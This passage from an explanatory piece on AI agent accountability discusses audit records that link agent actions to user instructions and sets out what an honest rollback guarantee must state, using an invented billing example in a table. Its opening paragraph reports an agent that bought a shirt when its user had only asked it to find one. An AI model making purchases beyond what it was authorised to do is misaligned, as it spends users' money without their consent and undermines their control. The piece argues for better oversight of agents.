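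Better records would help settle such disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The shop, the payment service and the agent's provider can each have accurate records, with nothing linking the charge to the user's instruction. A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it wouldn't expressly require records that connect all the companies involved.

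### What a rollback guarantee must state

A promise that users can "roll back anything the agent does" is false for any agent that can send a message outside the firm. An honest guarantee specifies the effects it covers, the deadline, the cost, what will remain afterwards and who will confirm the result. A guarantee for the firm's billing task might read as follows (the terms are invented).

| | Invoice 1041 | $200 card charge | Confirmation email |
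| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rollback does | Cancels the invoice | Refunds $200 | Deletes the email if it is still in the queue; otherwise sends a correction |
| Until when | The firm closes its monthly accounts | 90 days after the charge | Deletion until the email is sent; correction at any time |
| Cost to the firm | None | The $6 processing fee | None |
| What remains | A cancelled invoice in the accounts | A charge and a refund on the customer's statement, and several days without the money | After sending, whatever the customer learned or did |
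| Who confirms it | The runtime, by reading the invoice back | The payment service, by reporting a completed refund | The runtime can confirm a deletion; nobody can confirm that a correction repaired the harm |

The deadline has to leave enough time to detect the error. A 90-day refund period is enough for a firm that checks its payments every month, but a firm that checks only once a year will often miss it. The guarantee should also specify whether the refund must be requested or completed by the deadline, since a request made on the last day may time out.

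The terms must also cover requests whose outcome is still unknown when the rollback begins. If one of these requests is a charge, the firm should see it listed as unresolved, with the time of the next check and the name of the person who will handle it if that check fails.

Confirmation that a rollback is complete should come from the service's own records, not from the agent's report. If the rollback is a refund, the runtime should describe it as pending until the payment service confirms that the refund is complete.
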